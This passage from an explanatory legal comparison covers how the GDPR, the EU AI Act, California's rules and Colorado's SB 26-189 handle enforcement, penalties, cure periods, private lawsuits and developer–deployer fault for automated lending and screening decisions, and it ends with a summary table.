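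The CCPA does not apply to personal information covered by the federal financial-privacy law, which includes most of what people supply for a household loan. California's assessment requirement would therefore apply mainly to other data, such as information from sole traders seeking business loans. In Colorado, the lender would probably not have to do an advance assessment, because the Privacy Act exempts financial institutions and SB 26-189 does not require one. If the lender keeps the system for its own use, it is not a "developer" under SB 26-189.

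### Who can act on a breach?

Individuals have the most options under the GDPR. They can complain to a data protection authority, sue the controller and claim compensation, including for distress. The authority can fine a company without warning it first. The maximum fine for breaching Article 22 is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to carry out an impact assessment is €10 million or 2%, on the same basis.

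European data protection authorities have already fined companies over automated decisions. In November 2024 Italy's authority fined the food-delivery company Foodinho €5 million, partly over automated decisions about its riders. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining automated rejections of credit card applications.

National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of the AI Act's high-risk duties. The European AI Office will supervise some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Fines for breaching most provider and deployer duties can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for small and medium-sized firms is the lower figure, and the 2026 changes extended this relief to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that these are firms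 with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

The €15 million fine does not cover breaches of Article 27, which requires the rights assessment. A lender that skips the assessment will therefore face whatever penalty national law sets, unless the AI Office supervises the lender. That office has the power to fine breaches of any applicable provision. People can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act gives them no right to compensation.

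In California, both the CPPA and the attorney general can enforce the rules. The maximum penalty at 2025 rates is $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if it is intentional or involves a child under 16. Businesses lost their automatic 30-day chance to fix violations in 2023, though the CPPA can consider voluntary efforts to fix them. Individuals can sue only over certain data breaches, so an applicant who never received a pre-use notice depends on the regulators. Neither regulator has enforced the ADMT rules yet because compliance is not due. But in September 2025 the retailer Tractor Supply agreed to pay the CPPA $1.35 million, partly because it had not told job applicants about their privacy rights.

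Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce SB 26-189. A breach is a deceptive trade practice, which carries a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Failing to send notices to 1,000 rejected applicants could in theory cost $20 million. In California, an unintentional breach affecting 1,000 people would cost at most about $2.7 million if regulators counted each person separately.

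Colorado companies will usually get a chance to avoid that penalty. If the attorney general considers a violation curable, he must give the company 60 days to fix it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement ends on 1 January 2030. The Colorado General Assembly gave his department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the law would need 0.4 of a full-time post. Even without the court order that now blocks enforcement, that budget would not pay for many investigations.

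### Sharing the blame in Colorado

SB 26-189 creates no new right to sue, but people can still bring discrimination claims under existing state law. The new law sets out how courts divide fault between developer and deployer in these cases. Suppose a landlord screens tenants with an automated tool, which leads the landlord to discriminate unlawfully against applicants from one ethnic group. If the landlord used the tool as its developer intended or advertised, the court divides fault according to each party's part in the violation. If the developer sold the tool only for marketing, the developer is not liable under these provisions.

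The law also voids contract terms that make one company cover the other's liability for discrimination, so a large developer cannot use its standard terms to pass its liability to a small landlord. The ban does not cover uses the developer did not intend, provided the developer met its documentation duties, and both companies can still buy insurance. But dividing fault may make it harder for the tenant to collect. SB 26-189 does not make each company liable for the whole amount unless existing law already does, so a tenant could lose the developer's share if the developer went bankrupt.

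| Law | Advance assessment | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Chance to cure | Can individuals sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, for high-risk processing | Data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of turnover (Article 22); €10 million or 2% (Article 35) | No right | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for providers and some deployers | National authorities; AI Office for some systems | €15 million or 3% of turnover for most high-risk duties | No general right | No right to compensation in the Act |
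| California rules | Yes | CPPA and attorney general | $2,663 per violation; $7,988 if intentional or involving a child under 16 | No right since 2023 | Only over certain data breaches |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (never enforced) | Yes, every year | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | Defence for some companies that found and fixed a violation | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | 60 days in most cases, until 2030 | No new right; discrimination claims remain |
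| Colorado Privacy Act | Yes, for some profiling | Attorney general and district attorneys | $20,000 per violation | No right since 2025 | No |
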